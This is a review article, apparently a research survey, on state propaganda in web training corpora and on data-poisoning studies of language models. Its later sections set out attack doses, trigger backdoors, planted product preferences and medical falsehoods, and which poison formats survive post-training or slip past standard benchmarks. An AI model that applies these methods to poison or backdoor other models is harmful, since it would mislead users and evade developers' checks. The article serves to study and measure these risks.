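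When Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese Wikipedia's text in the same way as for the state articles, 0.13% of documents matched, compared with 1.64% for the state articles. State-coordinated text was therefore about 12 times as common. They also report a ratio of about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it sets state wording found on any website against pages from Wikipedia's own site.

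### What a match means

Most matched documents share only some passages with a state article. When the research assistants compared the subjects of paired documents, they most often judged that there was no central focus, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. A page with one copied story among ten counts the same as a complete reprint.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since the researchers' list of 3,383 news sites may be incomplete. Still, the ten domains with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels, as well as a news site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee. These ten domains account for about 21,000 matches, or 0.7% of the total, so the copied text is spread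 across many sites.

Waight and colleagues think that standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often without instruction from above, and that this explains more of the matches than newspapers' scripts do. A company reporting on its own Party meeting might use the same stock phrases as the newspapers without hiding anything, so not all of the 3.1 million documents are inauthentic.

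The search also missed a lot because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese government scripts or controls. Waight and colleagues also matched a 5% sample of CulturaX against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of state television's evening news, and found a higher match rate than with the original collections. The 1.64% is a good estimate of the share of documents that reuse wording from the two original collections, but the share of Chinese web text that is state propaganda could be higher or lower.

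### What commercial models have memorized

Outsiders can't search the corpora of OpenAI or Anthropic, so Waight and colleagues gave five of the companies' models a memorization test. Models can reproduce only a small part of the text they trained on. Earlier research found that a model with 6 billion parameters could reproduce about 1%, and that the rate rises with model size and the number of times a text is repeated. A model would therefore usually fail the test on a random sentence from a random article, even if it had trained on that sentence.

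The researchers therefore looked for phrases that a model would be likely to memorize. They used a statistical method to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They also selected 1,000 control phrases typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its output with the real ending.

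Waight and colleagues called a phrase memorized if the output was close enough to the real ending. They counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the real ending, and divided by the length of the longer text. The result had to be below 0.4, so for an ending of 20 characters, an output with seven errors would still count as memorized.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the control phrases. *The Register That Trained the Chatbots* puts the rates for Claude Opus at roughly 9% for state phrases and 2% for control phrases. It describes the completions as verbatim, but near-copies also counted. When Waight and colleagues lowered the limit from 0.4 to 0.2, about half of the memorized phrases still qualified.

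A model might also complete a phrase correctly because it nearly always ends the same way. Waight and colleagues checked this by calculating the entropy of each opening,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the opening's occurrences in a sample of CulturaX that continue with ending $i$. An opening with only one ending has an entropy of zero. This was true of 44% of the control phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were generally harder to guess.

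The control phrases are an odd benchmark, however. Most of the published examples are website boilerplate, such as a notice that a site does not endorse the articles it republishes. The control openings occurred a median of 3,469 times in the CulturaX sample, compared with 89 for the state openings. If memorization depended only on repetition, the models should have memorized the controls much more often. OpenAI and Anthropic may have removed the boilerplate before training. If so, the gap between the two memorization rates is poor evidence that models memorize state media more readily than ordinary Chinese text. The rate for the state phrases is still good evidence that the models trained on this wording.

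But the models could have picked up the wording almost anywhere. One phrase that a model completed perfectly is a slogan about following Xi Jinping Thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could learn from many kinds of official documents. To find out whether the models had seen whole articles, Waight and colleagues took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They picked a passage of three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half of the passage. Between them, the models completed 37 different passages. Claude Opus completed the most, with 26, and Claude Sonnet completed one.

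Some of the 37 are weak evidence. Several are condolence telegrams from Xi to other heads of state, which follow a formula that a model could apply without having seen the particular telegram. Others are harder to explain that way. For example, Claude Opus completed a passage about the training of legal officials without a single wrong character.

Much of the memorized text is routine, such as the announcement of a public holiday. Waight and colleagues tested in separate studies whether models adopt the government's views.

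*Memorization Evidence* repeated the phrase test in 2026 on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that newer and larger models had higher completion rates, and that models again completed state phrases more often than control phrases. Three of the ten models come from Chinese companies, which probably train on more Chinese text anyway.

The comparison with the older models is not exact. The researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. They counted a correct ending anywhere in the output, and rescored the older models the same way instead of checking only the start. But the newer models could write up to 256 tokens and the older ones only 64, so a match could appear in more text. Larger models also memorize more of everything, so the higher rates don't show that companies now train on more state media.

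### Russian and Chinese operations in Common Crawl

In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab looked for covert operations as well as open state media by searching Common Crawl for pages from particular websites. It then gave the openings of some articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. It chose a base model because post-training can hide what a chatbot has memorized.

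| Source | What Common Crawl contains | Result of the memorization test |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No test, since most articles are newer than the model's data |
| RT article on biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's news site | Nearly 10,000 pages | No text reproduced |
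| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells in every page checked | No text reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word |

The number of Pravda pages grew about a thousandfold in a year but is still small compared with the network's output. The 40,000 pages equal about three weeks of publishing by the network's US site alone, at its early 2025 rate. If they passed Olmo 3's cleaning steps at the average rate, only about 500 would remain, though readable news articles probably pass at a higher rate.

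DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence on Pravda covers only the collection of pages and doesn't show that any model has trained on them.

An RT article from January 2023 promoted a false Kremlin claim about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening, Llama reproduced almost all of the article. DFRLab attributes this to the article's many captures in Common Crawl, but deduplication should have removed most of those. Schafer and colleagues found copies of RT articles on about 400 other domains, so slightly altered copies elsewhere may also have helped the model memorize the text.

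DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce anything from the site of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, and concluded that the operation had made little progress in compromising models. A failed memorization test is weak evidence for this, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, as happens with most text. Ten thousand different articles that each appear once are much harder to detect with a memorization test than one article that appears 17 times.

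Glassbridge, the group of Chinese public relations firms, seems to have kept its articles out of Common Crawl's archive by accident. Its news pages load their text with a script, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

The press releases on the same domains need no script. Llama reproduced almost word for word a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from other releases. But the CGTN release was also on PR Newswire, a press release service, so the model may not have learned it from Glassbridge.

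DFRLab's audit tested only a few texts on one model, so it can't establish how often models memorize propaganda. DFRLab chose Llama 3.1 because companies seldom release large base models, but acknowledges that it was about two generations behind the leading models by the time of the audit. The audit also had no control texts. Testing ordinary news articles that Common Crawl had captured equally often would show whether propaganda is easier to memorize.

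### Small shares of a corpus, large shares of a topic

Each of Common Crawl's monthly releases contains about two billion pages. If all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single release, they would make up

$$\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.002\%$$

of it. The pages accumulated over several releases, so the true share is lower still.

For an answer about a particular subject, the share of text on that subject matters more. What a model learns to predict after the name of a small Ukrainian village, for example, depends heavily on the few pages that mention the village. If a campaign supplies a share $s$ of all pages, a fraction $c$ of its pages concern the subject, and a fraction $a$ of all pages do, then its share of the pages on that subject is

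$$s_{\text{topic}} = s \times \frac{c}{a}.$$

Suppose 400 of the 40,000 Pravda pages are about fighting near this village, which 1,000 of the two billion pages mention. Then $s$ is 0.002%, $c$ is 1% and $a$ is 0.00005%, so Pravda's share of pages on the subject is 40%.

The Chinese results show the same effect in a real corpus. State-coordinated wording appears in 1.64% of all documents, but in up to 24% of those containing a political keyword.

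DFRLab expects that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" models' answers on issues relevant to Russian foreign policy. This skew is more plausible for subjects like the village than for the war as a whole.

### State media in other languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured overt state media on a much larger scale. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control the media they own or fund. They extracted every page from those outlets' websites that appeared in two open corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb2 for other languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing repeats across crawls.

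These pages had already passed the corpora's filters, so a developer could train on them directly. Not all of them are propaganda, because the dataset includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Li and colleagues distinguish these broadcasters from outlets whose content a government controls.

Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise since late 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. Over the whole period, state media, both controlled and independent, fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying these shares shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages.

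The result also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and these classify the US government's Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a far larger share of the text in some languages with little other web content. The last column of the table is the product of the first two figures.

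| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The Uyghur figure covers more than Chinese government text. The ratings also count Radio Free Asia as controlled, and that American broadcaster has published in Uyghur for years.

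State outlets supply 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found because Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted state wording on any website. About 12% of the CulturaX matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The two lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that a search by domain alone misses most of the state-coordinated text in Chinese.

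Russian state outlets account for 8.26 million of the English pages in WorldStateMedia. Even if half of these are repeats, the remainder is about a hundred times the number of English Pravda network pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

Russian outlets dominate state media coverage of some topics. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most of the ten topics related to Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements the researchers extracted. These percentages exclude private news organizations, which have also written a great deal about Crimea in English, so the Russian share of all text on these topics must be smaller.

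### Bot posts and spam

None of these studies counts posts by bots or fake accounts, and such counts are scarce. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would survive cleaning, but not how many existing comments are fake. *TeraGram* (2026) describes a large collection of Telegram messages and includes a check for automated posts. The check leaves out troll farms and AI-run accounts that imitate people, because these are harder to detect. The collection is also a research dataset, not a corpus for training models.

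The closest measurement is of commercial spam. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 2–3% of the Chinese content in open corpora such as mC4 is polluted, mostly by pornography and online gambling. CulturaX draws partly on mC4. Most of the polluted content is ordinary spam, not coordinated inauthentic content, but it shows that mass-produced text can get into a corpus in large amounts.

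Zhang and colleagues also found traces of spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the list of tokens into which the model splits text. Developers build such a list by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common. Of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters, 773, or 46.6%, came from gambling, pornography and similar material. Spam's share of these tokens is far higher than its share of the Chinese text, because spammers repeat phrases exactly while other writers vary their wording.

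Common tokens generally enter the vocabulary early, and Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. The estimate strictly applies to the sample from which OpenAI built the vocabulary. GPT-4o could explain only 44% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88% of ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the spam was in the pretraining data but missing from later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have removed much of it before pretraining began.

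A platform could measure bot posts directly by searching an open corpus for posts from fake accounts it has removed, much as Waight and colleagues searched for government scripts. It would need a different matching rule, because theirs would miss short posts. A post of 20 words has 16 five-word sequences. If a page with 900 such sequences contained the whole post, the similarity would be $16/\sqrt{16 \times 900} \approx 0.13$, too low to count as a match.

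## How many documents it takes to shift a model

The amount of harmful text in a corpus can be measured as a number of documents or as a share of all tokens. A thousand articles of 500 tokens each make up 0.0005% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, but only 0.000005% of a corpus of ten trillion. As corpora grow, a campaign of fixed size keeps its effect if the number of documents determines what a model learns, but weakens if the share does. Experiments show fairly clearly that the number matters for behaviours that a trigger switches on. The share probably matters more for claims that other text contradicts, but there is less evidence for this, and it comes from small models.

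### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

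The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a model gives to the average token. Text was visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

Each main run used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the larger one. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the documents' share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller.

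This result fits an earlier experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which planted a similar gibberish trigger in models that all trained on 100 billion tokens. The attack clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens (one million) were poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (100,000). Souly and colleagues' threshold is inside that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The earlier experiment could not have shown that the count matters rather than the share, because the two always rise together in a corpus of fixed size.

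The 250-document result applies to base models, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before any post-training. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The effect slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

Documents also vary in length, so counting them is an imprecise measure. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' tests average about 50, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of the poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues nevertheless use the 250-document threshold to estimate that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million web pages, which may be too low. But Souly and colleagues suspect that poisoning a model takes a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text.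 If so, many short documents might work nearly as well as long ones.

### Why a belief is harder to plant than a trigger

Commentators have overstated the result. DFRLab cites it as showing that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models, without mentioning the trigger. A reader could conclude that 250 Pravda articles would change what a chatbot says about Ukraine, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the 405 billion of the Llama model in DFRLab's own audit. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

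A rare trigger meets no contrary evidence, because almost nothing else in the corpus contains it. A contested claim does. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model only learned how often one thing follows another. If $k$ planted documents give one answer to a question and $m$ ordinary documents give another, the model would give the planted answer with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

For a trigger, $m$ is close to zero, so the probability is close to 1 regardless of corpus size. For a contested claim, $m$ grows with the corpus. If one ordinary document in a million contradicts the claim, a corpus of 100 million documents has 100 that do, and the probability with 250 planted documents is 71%. A corpus of ten billion documents has 10,000, and the probability drops to 2.4%.

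These percentages are only illustrative, because real models also generalize from related text and may give more weight to some kinds of writing than others. But *Layer of Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern in existing models that were further pretrained on data containing false versions of facts. The models came to prefer the false answer in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1, 27–33% at 0.5, and more than 55% at 0.9 or above. No campaign could supply a tenth of an entire corpus, but one might supply a tenth of the text on a narrow topic, such as fighting near a small Ukrainian village.

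*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) also separates the two kinds of poisoning. Its training documents are misinformation collected from Facebook, which is much more like coordinated content than random tokens are. The false claim can affect any answer on the topic.

### Planting preferences and medical falsehoods

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change models' preferences without a trigger. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. The poisoned documents were short conversations in which a user asked for a comparison and an assistant gave the planted answer, which was always wrong for the factual comparisons.

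The researchers kept ten questions per pair out of training and checked, for each one, whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence with the planted answer than to one with the opposite answer. Even after post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

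Zhang and colleagues tested beliefs only at a poison rate of 0.1%. The 0.001% rate in their abstract applies to the gibberish trigger. However, they seem to have planted all 100 preferences in the same models, in which case each preference got about one million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

They considered a total rate of 0.1% practical because an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus they had in mind. That argument is much weaker now because Wikipedia is only about 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's data, so the same attack would poison less than 0.003% of them.

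Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical claims instead of product preferences. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, again 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the researchers measured this with adversarial prompts, and that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. A developer who ran only those benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

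This is better evidence about contested claims than the product comparisons are. Alber and colleagues report in their supplement that most mentions of medical terms in The Pile, an open corpus they examined, come from PubMed's biomedical papers and abstracts. The false articles were therefore probably mixed with a lot of reliable text on the same subjects, and they still had a small effect.

When Alber and colleagues extrapolated to larger models, they assumed that the effect depends on misinformation's share of the training data. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes their estimate that a model trained on two trillion tokens would require 40,000 articles, compared with 2,000 for a corpus one-twentieth the size. If only the count mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. Writing even 40,000 articles would cost less than $100, but getting that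 many into a corpus is much harder than getting 2,000 in.

### Small doses in small models

Graf and colleagues measured how the effect on preferences changes with the dose and with model size. They took three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts that all favoured the same company, used 40 as poison and 20 for testing, and pretrained a separate set of models. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured name than clean models of the same size did. The token counts differ by model size because the researchers used about 40 training tokens per parameter.

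| Parameters | Poison rate | Poison tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
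| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest rate, the largest base model preferred the favoured name in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. The dose behind this rise of 11.2 points is

$$1.3\text{ billion} \times 40 \times 0.00001 = 520{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or roughly 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens. There were only 40 different texts, so the model saw each of them about 260 times. A hundred times as much poison raised the effect only to 19.0 points.

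Neither the share of poison in the training data nor the number of poison tokens fully explains how far the base models' preferences shifted. The model with 65 million parameters at a share of 0.01% and the one with 709 million at 0.001% received almost the same number of poison tokens and shifted by similar amounts, although the shares differ tenfold. When both models had a share of 0.001%, the larger one shifted almost four times as far. But a model with 150 million parameters shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poison tokens, more than the largest model did after 520,000.

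The count may have mattered so much here because the planted preferences are invented. An ordinary corpus probably contains very little about whether pilots prefer Boeing's cockpits to Airbus's, so little of it would contradict the planted documents. That makes such a preference more like a rare trigger than a disputed claim about the war in Ukraine. Graf and colleagues did not vary the amount of contrary text, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

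### How much post-training removes

Post-training removed most of the effect, and a larger fraction of it in larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. After post-training, the largest model's preference for the favoured name was only 2.3 to 3.3 points above the clean model's, and a hundredfold increase in the dose made no clear difference.

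Differences this small are hard to interpret. The test used 20 texts for each of three pairs, and 2.3 points equals between one and two of those 60 comparisons. The model with 709 million parameters shifted less after the highest dose (0.9 points) than after the lowest (1.5), which also suggests that much of the variation is noise.

Larger models may learn more from the same post-training examples. The change of format could also matter, because Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison and each post-trained model in chat format. If a larger model ties a preference more closely to the format it was learned in, the preference could seem to disappear when the format changes.

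The format of the poison also mattered. The results in the table come from texts that labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also trained models on texts without these labels, which look more like ordinary comments. The largest base model shifted by 18.2 points, but after post-training it was 0.3 points below the clean model. In the smallest model, the unlabelled texts left an effect of 9.0 points, which was larger than the effect of the labelled ones.

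Other studies don't find the same decline with model size. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and planted beliefs after post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more complicated triggered behaviour survived post-training better in larger models, although 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens left only a very weak effect.

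Graf and colleagues' models are also tiny by commercial standards, and their post-training consisted only of example conversations. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on judgements of which answers are better, and the planted beliefs survived that too. But both studies compared the probabilities that models assigned to prepared sentences, and a shift of a few points on such a test may rarely change what a chatbot writes.

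### The same dose in a ten-trillion-token run

To match Graf and colleagues' lowest dose in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a campaign would have to plant very different amounts of content depending on whether the share or the count matters. The last row of the table assumes that about 4% of comments planted on crawled pages survive extraction and filtering, as in their cleaning test.

| | Original run | Ten trillion tokens, same share | Ten trillion tokens, same count |
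|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison rate | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.000005% |
| Poison tokens | 520,000 | 100 million | 520,000 |
| Comments in the corpus | about 10,000 | 2 million | about 10,000 |
| Comments to post | about 260,000 | about 50 million | about 260,000 |

A spam network could post 260,000 comments without much trouble, but 50 million would be a major operation, and all of them would have to push the same preference.

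At 300 tokens each, the roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl contain 12 million tokens, which is 23 times the dose in the last column and an eighth of the dose in the middle column. The pages cover many subjects, so the dose for any one claim is far smaller, and cleaning would reduce it further.

### How damage grows with the poison rate

A theory from September 2026 addresses a more general question, namely how much a model's overall quality suffers as the poison rate rises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained poisoned models and matching clean ones and compared their perplexity on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity approximately follows a power law,

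$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

In the training runs, the exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and the researchers prove that a smooth account of poisoning can't produce such an exponent. In that account, $a$ should be 2. A little poison should move the model's weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the clean model sits at the lowest point of its loss, where the surface is flat, a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance, so halving the poison would remove three-quarters of the damage.

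The proposed explanation is that a few rare examples carry much of the useful information. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the chance that an example's strength exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. The learning method limits the influence of extreme examples. A strict limit discards useful information, while a loose one gives the poison more influence. With the best compromise, the exponent $a$ equals $q/(q+2)$ if data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and $2-2/q$ if data is plentiful. For $q=4$ these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poison would remove only 37% of the damage in the first case and 65% in the second.

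In this model, reducing an already small dose helps less than a smooth relationship would imply. But Halder and colleagues studied overall quality, at higher poison rates than the attack experiments used. Alber and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that a model can learn a false claim and still predict ordinary text as well as before. The fitted values of $a$ and $C$ also changed with model size and training time, so they don't provide a general rate of damage per unit of poison.

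### Two results from fine-tuning

Two studies from November 2026 address how many documents it takes to shift a model, but both fine-tuned existing models rather than testing pretraining. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any fact in its prompt as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts and then tested it on 80 others. Before fine-tuning, the model acted on the test facts without citing the prompt in 8% of responses. This rose to 21% with one document per training fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

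Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model's habit of accepting facts from the prompt carried over to facts it had never trained on. The gains slowed after about 100 documents per fact, but this figure is not the number needed to plant a false fact. To plant a single fact in a model's weights for comparison, they used 10,000 documents about it, and they did not look for the smallest number that would work.

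Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a planted trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

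The ordinary lists seem to supply a contrast. With only the poisoned lists, the model can't tell whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. The ordinary lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model in which the student learns a fraction

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

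of the trait. Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to blaming the task and the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 0.76, but unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

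In the German experiment, replacing all the ordinary lists with general instructions reduced the effect to zero. The attack needed about 500 poisoned examples even when there were 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean text therefore doesn't always prevent an attack, but the cases where it fails depend on a trigger, which most coordinated content lacks. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment.

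## What a model learns from repeated false claims

Web corpora contain many mistakes, yet language models usually answer simple factual questions correctly. One reason is that, for most well-known facts, far more pages give the true answer than any particular false one, and models recall frequent facts better. *LMEnt* (2025) confirmed the link between frequency and recall by tracking which facts a model gained and lost during pretraining. The link was loose, since the model also forgot some very frequent facts and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

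Another possible reason is that mistakes tend to vary. People who get a date wrong give different dates, while everyone who gets it right gives the same one. This might protect a model against scattered errors, but it would not help against a campaign that repeats the same wrong date.

### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems to separate the effect of false claims agreeing with each other from the effect of how often they appear. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so right and wrong answers were equally common. In one corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule, so a model that learned the rule could predict the wrong answer.

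The obvious test is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, but this favours the correct answer for a reason that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, there are four possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives 50% to 12 and 12.5% to each wrong answer. The correct answer beats every rival four to one, although the model expects a wrong answer just as often as a right one. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce. If $c$ is the probability of the correct answer and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the correct answer's share is

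$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}.$$

In the example, the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 4 \times 0.125)$, or 50%. A higher score means that the model favors the correct answer more than frequency explains.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
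| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% |
| 3.1 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The 86-million-parameter model only modestly preferred correct answers to random errors. Comparing the correct answer with only the one error in the corpus would have given a score of 77.6% instead of 59.0%. The smallest models' very low scores are partly an artefact, because these models give a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in their training data. The two largest models had a different design and a bigger set of problems, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the others.

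The correct answer had no advantage at any size when the competing answer followed a consistent false rule. Scores fell just below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability.

The model then preferred the more frequent answer. It chose the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. With four different errors for every correct solution, the correct answer got 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it.

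One exception was a consistent rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps right. The correct answer got 55.6% against it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule let it compete with the truth.

### The compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the difference between random and consistent errors in terms of compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to describing it in few bits. One rule can describe a whole set of consistent errors, while a model has to memorize random errors one at a time. If this is why models learn the truth over random errors, then the more memory a false rule takes to store, the less probability a model should assign to it relative to the truth.

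An experiment with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants at first seemed to be evidence for compression. As the rules got longer, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the single wrong answer in the corpus. When Krestnikov counted every possible wrong answer, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not fully learned the longer rules, so they spread their probability over several wrong answers, each of which received little. A similar experiment with several competing rules failed for the same reason, and Krestnikov withdrew both as evidence.

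Whether the model could predict the error did make a difference. When one digit of the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus contained, the larger models learned the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to 43–45%. When the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the models could not learn, the share stayed above 50%. Even with a share below 50%, the correct answer can still outscore the false one. In the 474-million-parameter model, it got 65% when compared only with the wrong answer the corpus had used.

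### From arithmetic to politics

Krestnikov suggests that coordinated errors could get past filters that rely on diversity, but makes no claims about commercial models. The connection with propaganda is also looser than it may appear, because repeating an error doesn't by itself make it consistent in the sense of these experiments. Even in the random corpus, each problem had only one wrong answer. The consistent errors did better because a model could use the false rule it had learned from some problems to predict the wrong answers to others.

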